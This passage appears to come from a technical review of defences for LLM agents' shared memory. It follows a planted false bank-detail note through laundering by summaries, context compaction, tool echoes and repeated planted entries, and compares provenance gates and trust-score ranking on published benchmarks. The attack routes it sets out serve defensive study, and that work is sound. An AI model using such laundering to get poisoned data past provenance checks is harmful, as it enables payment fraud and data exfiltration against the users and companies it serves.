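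Repairing the memory does not bring the money back. Wang and colleagues exclude irreversible actions outside the system, and a bank transfer may be one of them. If the company has also logged which entries each transfer relied on, it can give its bank a list of every payment that used the false account, including those that other agents prepared from E7 and E8.

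## Limiting what an entry may cause by where it came from

Suppose an invoice for €8,400 is due. The payments agent has found E3, the note with false bank details for the supplier, and proposes to transfer the money to that account. The read rule has already allowed the agent to read E3, but the company can still prevent the loss if another rule tests whether E3 may determine where a payment goes.

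That rule concerns the entry's authority, meaning what the entry may cause once an agent has read it. Authority is separate from permission to read, which depends on both the agent and the entry. The payments agent may need to know that somebody is announcing a change of bank, and may tell a clerk about it, but it should not make a payment on the strength of that entry, just as an office should not pay on the strength of an unsigned letter.

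The natural basis for an entry's authority is its origin, the channel through which its content first entered the system. E3's origin is a web page. This basis is difficult to use because information about an entry's origin gets lost.

### Three ways to launder E3

The simplest way is a summary. E7, the account summary made partly from E3, gives the fraudster's account under a colleague's name. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a language model condenses web pages, emails and tool results into memories. In cases derived from the AgentDojo benchmark, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The models were small and the prompt did not ask them to track sources, so a careful developer would probably get lower rates.

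Even when an agent has no memory feature, its program condenses the earlier part of a session when the session nears the model's context limit. Developers call this compaction. *Compaction Laundering* stresses that this step is mandatory, so nobody decides whether the content is worth storing.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, and each time the summary appeared as a message from the user. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, and a notice from an attacker, included only as data, named a different account. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to that account, but permissions derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another.

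A trusted tool can make the content of E3 look trusted by repeating it. The payments agent sends the account number from E3 to a checking tool, which tests only whether the number is well formed and returns "valid" with the number. The number now appears in the output of a trusted tool.

The fraudster can also publish the same details on three sites. The research agent then stores three notes, and a rule that accepts any claim that appears in two entries will accept the account. This problem can also occur without an attacker. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that kept saving rewritten versions of an old recommendation until they crowded out the correction.

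### CaMeL and Fides

CaMeL is one of two earlier designs that track where data came from while an agent works on a task. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted material. A second model, which has no tools, reads that material and extracts values from it. An interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks the tags before every tool call.

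*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system that labels everything in the context. When an untrusted result would lower the label of the whole context, Fides can store it in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under policy enforcement. Microsoft (2026) offers Fides as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework.

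Both designs concentrate on a single run, so their labels would not reach the payments agent nine days later unless the memory stored them.

### Authority fixed when an entry is written

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, extends the idea to stored entries. In this design, TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model records the origin of each entry at the moment of writing. It uses the channel the content arrived on and never the wording:

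| Origin | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Act | E6, the bank details a clerk copied from the contract |
| Trusted tool | Act | An amount from the invoice system |
| Agent | Inform | An agent's own conclusion |
| Untrusted external | None | A web page |

"None" means that an entry may not cause any consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data outside. An agent may still mention the entry in an answer, together with its origin.

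Under this table alone, E3 would count as an agent's note because the research agent wrote it. The design therefore gives a derived entry at most the trust level of its least trusted source, in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. E3 is untrusted because it came from an untrusted web page, and E7 is untrusted because it came from E3. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all of its inputs were trusted, so the checking tool can't make the account number trusted.

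Xu and colleagues apply almost the same rule to single claims instead of whole entries. Under their version, the delivery dates in E7 could keep the authority of the invoice history while the account number stayed untrusted. This preserves more useful information, but the memory has to record which source supports which claim.

Louck calls a defence D malleable if an attacker can raise an entry's authority through some transformation τ that involves no genuine approval. D is non-malleable if

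D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

for every entry x and every sequence τ of summaries, echoes and planted repetitions. The term comes from *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017), which sets conditions for programs that deliberately raise trust in data or release secrets. The older theory uses secrecy labels to limit when a program may raise trust. Louck's model has only trust levels, so it borrows the general idea more than the exact condition.

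Some outside information is true and useful, so the design has two ways of letting it support an action:

- At least two independent trusted sources give the same value. They must have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and share no upstream data. The company's supplier register and a bank's account confirmation service might qualify.
- The user approves the exact action. The approval covers the tool, the value, the amount, a random number and the time, and works once. If somebody swaps the account after the clerk has approved the payment, the approval no longer fits.

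The monitor also records every decision in a hash chain.

### Running the decision on E3

The algorithm starts from the security-relevant value v of a proposed action a, which for a payment is the destination account. Let U be the untrusted entries the agent retrieved that support v, and C the independent trusted sources that confirm v. Then

allow(a) ⟺ U = ∅ ∨ |C| ≥ 2 ∨ the user has freshly approved a

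For the €8,400 payment this gives:

| Destination | U | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account in E3 | E3 | None | Deny |
| The same account, taken from summary E7 | E7 | None | Deny |
| The same account, repeated by the checking tool | The tool's output | None | Deny |
| The same account, in three planted notes | All three notes | None | Deny |
| The account in E6 | None | Not needed | Allow |
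| A real new account, in the register and confirmed by the bank | The note announcing it | Register, bank | Allow |
| A real new account, so far only in the register | The note announcing it | Register | Deny until a clerk approves |
| The account in E3, after a clerk approves the transfer | E3 | None | Allow |

The fraud fails in the first four rows even though no check identifies E3 as false. It succeeds in the last row because a clerk can approve the request without telephoning the supplier. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation prompts cause fatigue and make deception easier, so the company should keep these requests rare and show where the account number came from.

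The published algorithm has gaps that a developer would need to close. It checks only for untrusted support, so if the payments agent invents or mistypes an account number, U is empty and the payment goes through. Requiring a trusted source for every destination would prevent this. The company would also have to run the check on the amount, as well as the account, to catch a false amount from an emailed invoice.

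When two sources confirm a claim, the design permanently raises the authority of the whole supporting entry. If a note contained one confirmed fact and one false one, the false one would gain the same authority. The company could avoid this by storing one claim per entry.

### The three theorems

Louck's desired property is that an entry of untrusted origin can cause a consequential action only if k independent trusted sources confirm the entry or the user approves the action. The theorems assume that the monitor labels every origin correctly, and that the attacker cannot forge labels, break cryptography or control the channel through which users approve actions. They apply to a model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and k = 2.

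1. Any gate that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that depends on content, is malleable and can reach a state that violates the property. The sequence is to write untrusted text, paraphrase it and act.
2. Without origin labels at the time of writing, the model can reach a violation.
3. With such labels, and release only by k independent sources or the user's approval, the gate is non-malleable and none of the 3,270 reachable states violates the property.

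The first theorem is too strong as worded. A gate that refuses every entry never violates the property, whatever an attacker does to the text. The theorem must be intended only for gates that let some harmless-looking entries act. The checking program, TLC, can test only the gates written into the model, so the step to "any gate" is supported only by argument.

Fei and colleagues prove a more careful version for systems that see text but not its author. Let p_L be the chance that such a system admits a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it admits one from a forged record. Then

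p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right side is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. If the fraudster's notice looks exactly like a real one, the distance is zero and the system must accept both equally often. It can refuse both, but then it ignores real changes of bank.

The second theorem shows that this design fails when it loses its labels. It doesn't rule out a different design that works without them.

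For the third theorem, TLC checked every reachable state of a small model and found no order of writing, paraphrasing, confirming and acting that breaks the property. Louck also confirmed with TLC that every possible step from a state satisfying a stronger condition, whether or not that state is reachable, preserves the condition. A hand-written argument extends the result to any number of entries and sessions. It looks sound, because none of the steps depends on how many entries there are.

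The number 3,270 is weak evidence about a real memory. The model allows an action only if it satisfies the property, so the result is true by construction, as Louck acknowledges. The model also contains no language model, no wrong labels and no mistakes about which entry supplied the account number. Louck tested the actual code separately, with 120 configurations of actions and 64 sets of confirming sources, but those tests cover programming errors, not the model's assumptions.

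Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) went further for a related design in *PerMIT*, with computer-checked proofs that cover runs of any length for a single user. They too caution that a proof about a model does not show that a deployed program matches the model.

### Tests on eight models

Louck built a benchmark with scenarios from 12 fields, including finance, payroll and healthcare, and ran it on eight models from six companies. The percentages for attacks show how often the attacker's action went through:

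| Defence | Direct poison | Laundered poison | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions executed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage checks | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within a session, with memory assumed clean | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

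Most of the results in this table follow from the rules of the defences. Without protection, laundering succeeded in 74% of trials through a summary, 68% through a tool's echo and 61% through repeated claims, an average of 68%. The lineage rule stops only repeated claims, which reduces that rate to 0 and the average to 47%. The real measurement is the unprotected average, which shows how often these models carried out a laundered attack when nothing stopped them.

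Even the 68% does not predict how often attacks would succeed in other scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the attacker's action in 67% of trials for every kind of laundering, but in only 5% to 10% of unprotected trials in a companion study with other scenarios. The rate was exactly two thirds in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and laundering method, which suggests that the benchmark repeats a few scenarios and that in most of them the attack always succeeds or always fails. TMA-NM blocked all 192 attempts per method, but the reported upper limit of 2% on the attack success rate is probably too low if many of those attempts were nearly identical.

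The third column shows that TMA-NM does not block everything, but it covers only legitimate actions that already had two trusted sources. All legitimate actions without two trusted sources needed a confirmation, and Louck did not measure how common these are in real work. At the example company, most changes of bank would be in this group.

#### Removing parts of the design

The companion study tested stored attacks that wait for a trigger. TMA-NM allowed none of 4,032, and agents completed 96% of the legitimate tasks, the same as without a defence. Louck then removed one mechanism at a time:

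| Version | Attack success: blatant / disguised / forged confirmation | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 0% / 0% / 0% | 96% |
| No origin labels | 44% / 28% / 22% | 96% |
| No release by independent sources | 0% / 0% / 0% | 77% |
| No decision log | 0% / 0% / 0% | 96% |

The labels provide all the protection, and release by independent sources allows tasks that the labels would otherwise block. The log only helps people investigate afterwards.

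#### Could a better detector do the same?

A critic could say that the content detector was badly tuned. Louck therefore had three models score each entry from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varied the score at which the detector blocked an action, using 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions:

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) | Laundering attacks that succeeded (of 81) |
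|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 50 | 24 | 18 |
| 75 | All 27 | 21 |
| 100 | All 27 | 45 |

No threshold achieved both safety and full usefulness. A stronger judge might catch more of these particular attacks, but Fei and colleagues' bound implies that it could not distinguish between texts that look the same.

#### An existing memory and other people's attacks

Mem0 is a widely available memory system that uses a language model to extract and rewrite facts. Louck left it unchanged and kept the origin labels in the monitor's own record, where rewriting could not affect them. Across six models, the attack succeeded in half of 96 trials without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. Both versions completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. This is good evidence that a company can add the labels to a store it already uses, although the test included only two attack scenarios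 and two legitimate ones.

Louck also reproduced four published attacks. They succeeded in 38.2% of trials without a defence and 19.6% with lineage checks, but in none of the 1,152 trials with TMA-NM. These results weaken the objection that Louck designed the attacks to suit the defence.

### Were the rival defences fair?

Louck also wrote the versions of the rival defences, and their scores depend on the assumptions built into them. The third rival, modelled on CaMeL and Fides, treats retrieved memory as trusted. Jiang and colleagues object that its failures therefore apply to that configuration and not to every use of the two systems. If a developer labelled everything from memory as untrusted, a policy could block the payment, but it would also block many legitimate ones.

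The lineage rule assumes that a summary cuts the link to its source and that entries without a clear link are trusted. *MemLineage*, the system the rule imitates, is designed to keep an outside source's label on the stored entry through summaries and later sessions. Louck also tested a stricter rule that refuses unclear cases. The success rate of laundering by summary fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks using a tool's echo still worked in 74% of trials, and the rule refused every legitimate action with an unclear history.

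TMA-NM also needs a record of derivation, because without one the monitor couldn't trace E7 back to E3. The practical difference between the two approaches is therefore smaller than the terms "lineage" and "origin" suggest. They differ in whether a program outside the model keeps the record and whether the record covers tool inputs. Louck concedes that a lineage system with both features would be an instance of the same design.

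### Where the protection stops

The eight models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may attempt the attacker's action less often, or more often if they follow stored notes more closely. In either case, the gate should still block every attempt as long as it can trace an account number to the entries it came from, because its decision doesn't depend on the model.

Once text is in a model's context, it is hard to tell where a value came from. The fraudster could put half of the number in one note and half in another, and let the agent join them. Louck's companion study matched text to find the source, which an attacker could evade. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that NeuroTaint, a dedicated tracing tool, found 93.5% of the flows from sources to actions in 400 test scenarios. It traces them from records after the agent has run, and one missed flow in fifteen would be too many for payments.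 Fides avoids having to infer the source by keeping untrusted values in variables, so the model never handles the number itself.

The labels fail if an attacker controls a trusted channel. Louck argues that requiring two sources limits the damage, and tested this with sources that falsely confirm a planted value. One such source was not enough for an attack to succeed. With two independent ones, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring three sources restored the protection. Two false sources in the same domain also got past a check that simply counted sources, but not a monitor that treated them as a single source.

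This test doesn't cover the easier attack, in which an intruder changes the account in the supplier register. The value then comes from a trusted tool and U is empty, so the algorithm allows the payment without requiring a second source. The company should require two sources for bank details, whatever their origin.

Finally, TMA-NM does not prevent biased answers. If a clerk asks where the supplier banks, the agent may answer from E3, and the clerk may type that account into a payment request. The monitor then records the account number as coming from a user, with full authority. Jiang and colleagues prevent more of these cases by hiding untrusted entries from the main model until someone confirms the exact text. Their approvals are weaker, though, because one approval lets the agent reuse a value with the same tool later, whatever the amount or task.

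### From one agent to several

Louck's threat model excludes attacks through memory shared across agents, and the paper only suggests a federation of authorities that assign origins. The company's four agents would need at least four additions.

The labels must be kept on data in messages between agents as well as in the store. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three cooperating agents separately with CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent handled the text as untrusted but included it in its request to a notification agent, which by definition treats requests as trusted. The notification agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

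Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and 0.0% with the new channels. The channels lowered the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so the worked example of an attack is better evidence for the remedy than the benchmark average. The remedy also makes the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models.

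The company must count sources instead of agents. If the research, support and billing agents all repeat E3, they provide one piece of evidence, a web page. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) notes that an orchestrator can create the same problem by starting several agents on one question and then treating their agreement as confirmation. The monitor therefore has to trace each claim to its original source before counting the evidence. *PerMIT* makes a shared entry available to everyone after enough distinct users and agents confirm it, and none of the directly injected texts in its tests reached that stage. But its guarantees depend on how reliable the reviewers are, and four agents running on one model may all make the same mistake.

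A user's approval must reach the gate without an agent restating it. If a clerk tells the research agent to use the new account and the research agent tells the payments agent, the payments agent has only another agent's report of an approval. Fei and colleagues solve a similar problem in compaction by authenticating the user's words on arrival and carrying them forward unchanged. With several agents, the approval should also name the clerk, so the gate can check whether that clerk may approve payments.

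The company also has to keep the untrusted label from spreading over the whole store. Agents constantly write notes based on one another's notes, and many of these chains begin on the web. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how every item eventually carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. This is less of a problem for TMA-NM than for a rule that blocks all payments after an agent has read something untrusted, because TMA-NM checks only where the account number came from. The payments agent can have E3 in its context and still pay the account in E6, as long as the clerks keep entries like E6 up to date.

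## Trust scores in ranking and in approving actions

An origin rule either allows or forbids using the account number in E3, the false note, to decide where a payment goes. Many memory systems instead use a trust score, a number that moves an entry up or down in the search results without removing it. The payments agent could still find E3, but E6, the supplier's real bank details, should rank higher.

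*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) tries both approaches in a system that checks claims. One version drops documents from low-credibility sources before ranking, and another keeps them but lets credibility affect their rank. A hard rule suits a question with a definite answer, such as whether an agent has clearance for an entry, while a score suits a question of degree, such as how reliable a website is. If the company turned clearance into a score, the support agent would receive E1, the dispute note, whenever the note matched the query closely enough to outweigh the penalty for lacking clearance. *MAP-Graph* therefore applies permissions as a hard filter before ranking.

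### Adding trust or multiplying by it

Let s be an entry's similarity to the query and t its trust, both between 0 and 1. A system can add the two with weights, as *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) does, or multiply them:

sum = w_s · s + w_t · t

product = s · t

The numbers below are invented. E3 has the highest similarity because its wording is close to the query, and E2, the product note, is unrelated to the question.

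| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Sum, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3, false bank details | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| E6, real bank details | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| E2, product note | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

E3 comes first with a small trust weight and E6 with a large one, but a large weight also puts the irrelevant E2 above E3, and would equally put it above a true note from the web. The product gives a sensible order. A sum would give the same order with any trust weight between about 0.38 and 0.55 (if the two weights add up to 1), but the company would have to know the similarities in advance to choose a weight in that range, and the attacker can influence one of those similarities.

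Under the sum, E3 outranks E6 if

s₃ − s₆ > (w_t / w_s) · (t₆ − t₃)

and under the product if

s₃ / s₆ > t₆ / t₃

Here E3 would need more than 2.25 times E6's similarity to outrank it when similarity is multiplied by trust. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so E3 can never outrank E6 once E6's similarity reaches 0.45. Multiplication can therefore also push an untrusted entry out of a short list of results, if the memory holds enough trusted entries that match the query moderately well.

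Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested multiplication on 120 health documents. They gave each kind of source a fixed trust value, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. Over ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted false documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and for two queries it rose. The penalty also pushed down harmless documents from the same kinds of source, which can let a planted document move up. Ten queries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the test gives no reason to expect much protection from multiplication alone.

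The origin of the trust value matters as much as the formula. Sunil and colleagues, whose smaller repeat of the MINJA attack appears earlier, also built a defence in which a guard model's assessment of the text sets the initial score. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that confident wording alone earned a false statement a reliability of 0.96 when the system judged reliability from the text. Singh therefore uses the lower of two scores, one for the source and one for the content:

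t = min(provenance, content)

Confident wording can no longer raise an entry above the trust its source deserves. Attacks that flooded the memory with repeated false claims succeeded in 0% of cases, compared with 100% for simpler memories. However, the rule needs a way to track untrusted origins through summaries, and Singh describes one but did not build it.

### How MAP-Graph computes trust

*MAP-Graph*, published in August 2026, combines hard rules with a trust score. It first removes every entry the requesting agent may not read, and a derived entry's readers are the intersection of its sources' readers. It then ranks the remaining entries by similarity times trust and returns the best five. Trust is the product of six factors, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

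| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Source trust | The lowest trust among the recorded sources, or 0.80 if the record names none |
| Path integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 for untrusted or poisoned ancestry, 0.45 for private and 0.15 for revoked |
| Transformation | 1, minus 0.08 for an agent's message, 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each further step, but at least 0.35 |
| Permission | 1 if the agent may read the entry, otherwise 0 |
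| Verification | 1, plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| Writer's reliability | 0.95 by default |

If the company gives unknown web pages a source trust of 0.30, E3, counted as an agent's message, has a trust of 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.07. If the memory loses the record of the web page, E3's trust rises to 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.70. An attacker could therefore raise E3's trust about tenfold by laundering it in a way that breaks the link to its source. The company could prevent this by giving entries without a recorded source a low default trust.

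The score also affects what an agent may do. Before the agent answers or acts, a gate recomputes the trust scores of the supporting entries. It requires at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an action of low or medium risk, and 0.85 for a high-risk action such as a payment. With a score of 0.07, E3 fails every threshold. If its score were 0.70, it could support a change to the supplier's record, but not a payment.

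The threshold applies to the highest trust score among the supporting entries, so an action can pass with one high-trust entry even if several others have low trust. For high-risk actions, a hard rule prevents this by blocking the action if any supporting entry has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor. But if the gate counts E3 among the entries supporting a payment, it blocks the payment even when the account number came from E6. A fraudster could then stop payments to a supplier by planting a note. Louck's gate avoids this problem because it checks only the origin of the account number.

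### Why 95% success can mean 73% exact decisions

*MAP-Graph* includes a test on 2,700 synthetic tasks from corporate work, software engineering and research. In each task, four agents work in a fixed order, and the system then decides how to handle a simulated action. The right decision was to allow the action in 960 tasks, block it in 1,140, redact something in 390 and verify the evidence again in 210. The test used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ran each method once.

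The system achieved 94.96% task success but only 72.70% exact decisions. The difference comes from how the two measures treat interventions, meaning any decision other than allowing the action:

| Outcome | Tasks | Counts as a success | Counts as exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right decision | 1,963 | Yes | Yes |
| An intervention was right, but the system chose a different kind | 601 | Yes | No |
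| The system intervened when it should have allowed the action | 95 | No | No |
| The system allowed an action it should have stopped | 41 | No | No |

Counting any intervention as a success is reasonable for a measure of safety, since redacting a report that the system should have blocked may prevent the harm. It is too generous for a measure of usefulness, because it counts a success even when someone who needs a redacted report gets nothing. A system that blocked everything would have scored 64.4% on task success and 42.2% on exact decisions, about the same as the version without memory (65.5% and 40.4%). The best evidence that MAP-Graph does not simply block everything is that it allowed 90.22% of harmless tasks.

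### Which parts protected the memory

Removing parts of the system shows what each contributes:

| Version | Task success | Exact decisions | Poisoned tasks allowed | Observed unauthorised reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.96% | 72.70% | 0% | 0% |
| No permission filter | 96.00% | 78.63% | 0.22% | 100% |
| No trust score | 87.37% | 56.44% | 0% | 0% |
| No rules on bad ancestry | 70.67% | 43.15% | 32.89% | 0% |
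| No action gate | 69.44% | 42.63% | 34.89% | 0% |

Removing the permission filter made the system more useful because agents had more information. The gate still stopped nearly all prohibited actions, and measured leakage from private entries stayed at zero, but every observed attempt at an unauthorised read succeeded. Someone who tested only final results would consider this version an improvement, even though agents had received text they were not authorised to see.

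The hard rules provide most of the protection against poisoning. Without the trust score, the system still allowed no poisoned task, but unsafe actions across all tasks rose from 1.52% to 8.56%. When *MAP-Graph* removed the rules on bad ancestry but kept the scores and numerical thresholds, the system allowed about a third of the poisoned tasks. One likely reason is that a single trusted entry is enough to pass a threshold.

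The version without memory allowed 33.56% of poisoned tasks, even though it had no stored entries to mislead it. Much of the rate for poisoned tasks must therefore reflect the model's general readiness to allow actions, so the experiment supports the gate better than it supports ranking by trust.

### Plain false statements in a memory

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), also published in August, tested Aegis, an open-source memory from Karunanidhi's own company, on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges asserting it. In one case, the wrong answer was that the user had 15 playlists on a music service, when the correct number was 20. The planted exchanges contained no instructions and were not optimised for the search to retrieve them.

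These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The search returned 15 entries per question, and planted text filled 20% of the context, so on average the search returned all three entries planted for that question. For every question, a planted entry ranked first.

Aegis screens each entry before storing it, but the screening rejected none of the 360. To reject "15 playlists", it would have had to know the right number already. With a language model as its last stage, the screening did catch 83% of the indirect injections in another benchmark, and it wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. (The abstract pairs the 83% with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate is from a version that had no language model and caught 62%.)

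Aegis also adds a trust term to similarity when it ranks entries. Entries from outside have a trust of 0, and the user's own conversations have 0.7. Karunanidhi tried two trust weights and then repeated the test with harmless entries from outside:

| What the memory contained | Trust term off | Trust weight 0.15 | Trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted entries | 0.850 | Not tested | Not tested |
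| Planted entries | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| Planted entries and many harmless outside entries | 0.317 | Not tested | 0.700 |
| No planted entries, but the true answers came from outside | 0.858 | Not tested | 0.042 |

With its default trust weight of 0.15, Aegis was only slightly more accurate than no defence, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.80). The weight was too small to offset the planted entries' higher similarity. With a similarity weight of 0.60 and a trust difference of 0.7, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted entries' similarity was higher by 0.32.

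The heavier weight, combined with a similarity weight of 0.45, raises the margin to 0.544. This helped against the planted entries, but when the true answers came from outside, the search found no evidence for any of the 120 questions, and the model nearly always declined to answer. The 0.700 in the third row is too favourable because the harmless outside entries there never contained the answer, so removing them also removed distractions.

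Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for a sum like this, because an attacker's advantage in similarity is about as large as the differences between ordinary entries. That is plausible, but Karunanidhi tested only two weights on one memory with one embedding model, which is not enough to establish it. Weights of 0.50 for similarity and 0.25 for trust, which were not tested, would give a margin of 0.35, just above the planted entries' advantage.

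The heavier weight also let some planted entries through. They filled 8.8% of the context in the main test, whereas genuine outside evidence got no places in its own test. Text written to match the question can get past a penalty that keeps out an ordinary true note, which makes the case against the trust term stronger than if it had excluded both equally.

### Reserving places for trusted entries

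Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many places in the context untrusted entries may take and reserving the rest for trusted ones. A planted entry could not gain extra places by matching the question more closely, and a penalty could not push out all outside information. Karunanidhi did not build or test this.

The published numbers allow a rough check. The planted entries took 3 of the 15 places for each question, so a limit of three untrusted entries would have changed nothing. A limit of one would have kept out two of them, but the third would probably have taken the only untrusted place because it matched best. A true outside note would then still be left out. The proposal guarantees a place for an untrusted entry, but not necessarily for the useful one.

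For the company, a limit of one would put E6 and E3 side by side in the payments agent's context, with E3 presented as the newer information. The company would still need the origin rule for payments. It would also need correct labels, because a laundered E3 could take one of the reserved places. Karunanidhi accepts this and regards the limit as a complement to origin labels.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) instead uses a hard filter, which excludes entries that fail an admissibility rule from the candidates. Attack success stayed between 6.2% and 7.1% regardless of how many entries the search returned, because a longer list could add only admissible entries. However, a filter based on origin alone would lose true outside information, just as the heavier weight did.

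### Whether the two studies conflict

MAP-Graph allowed no poisoned task, while the trust term in Aegis either did almost nothing or removed useful evidence. MAP-Graph multiplies similarity by trust and Aegis adds the two, but that may not explain the different results. Under multiplication, with the trust of 0.07 calculated above, E3 would need about 14 times the similarity of an entry with a trust of 0.95 to rank equally. In a large memory with plenty of trusted entries, multiplication would probably exclude true outside notes along with E3.

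The attacks and measures explain more of the difference. *MAP-Graph* starts from records that already identify poisoned and untrusted sources, and some intervention was the right decision in all 450 poisoned tasks. None of its six task groups tests whether the system can still use a true answer from an untrusted source, which is where Aegis failed worst. *MAP-Graph* also measures decisions about actions, whereas Karunanidhi measures whether the model answers questions correctly. A gate that blocks every payment based on a web page can score perfectly on decisions without helping the agent find the supplier's real bank account.

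The results are therefore compatible, and neither gives much support to ranking by trust as the main defence. A fairer comparison would test both formulas on Karunanidhi's three versions of the memory, with and without an action gate.

Estimating trust better might help. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes the same dilemma for stored preferences, where an agent that trusts its memory is open to manipulation and one that distrusts it stops learning. Its model learns to infer whether a change is authentic, which improved both resistance to manipulation and the ability to learn. However, it had no reliable advantage over a provenance filter against attackers who adapt to the defence.

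### What attack success rate leaves out

If the company deleted its shared memory, the success rate of attacks through that memory would be 0%. Karunanidhi argues that this rate does not show whether a memory resisted an attack or the attack made it useless. Planted entries can push the true answer out of the context without getting the model to repeat the false one. The attack then counts as a failure, even though the user gets no answer.

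A defence can do similar damage. In the tests reported in *ATrust* (2026), attacks on CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini succeeded 0% of the time on the AgentDyn benchmark, but CaMeL also completed 0% of the tasks, even without an attack. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes a document search filter that rejected documents for repeating too many words from the query. The filter cut exposure to planted documents to 5.3% in one collection and 0.3% in another, but the quality of ordinary results, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.465 to 0.082 in the first and from 0.267 to 0.065 in the second.

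Papers also use the name for different events. Dash and colleagues count malicious writes to memory. *MAP-Graph* counts permitted actions in poisoned tasks. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) counts a success only if the agent acted safely with a clean memory but, with a poisoned one, did what the attacker wanted. It does not compare its rate with MINJA's because the threat models and measures differ. Percentages from different papers are therefore not a sound basis for ranking defences.

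Tests should report accuracy on ordinary questions, with and without an attack, beside the attack success rate. In Karunanidhi's main test, the attack cut the unprotected memory's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300, or 35% of its clean value. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) measures the related loss on harmless tasks that the attacker did not target. Tests should also check whether the poison works in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) does this by counting the runs in which the attacker achieves their goal in at least one session after planting the poison.

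Accuracy scores can also miss the problem of wrongly withheld memories. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attack. One used a language model to judge each retrieved memory and drop any that seemed untrustworthy. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of the questions lost at least one. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified dropping them, and 26 contained something relevant to the question. Yet accuracy changed by +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8, because the model could often answer without the missing memory. Bhowmik therefore recommends also reporting the share of memories wrongly withheld and the extra tokens the defence uses.

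An earlier version of the same study found that this defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but about two thirds of that loss came from running the defended agent on a different model from the undefended one. Comparisons of defences should therefore keep the agent's model the same.

The version of MAP-Graph without a permission filter had higher task success, more exact decisions and fewer unsafe actions than the complete one, so for a shared memory the company should also count unauthorised reads at the point where entries reach an agent. For the payments agent, it should count the correct payments that the gate stops or sends to a clerk, because clerks who get frequent requests are more likely to approve them carelessly.
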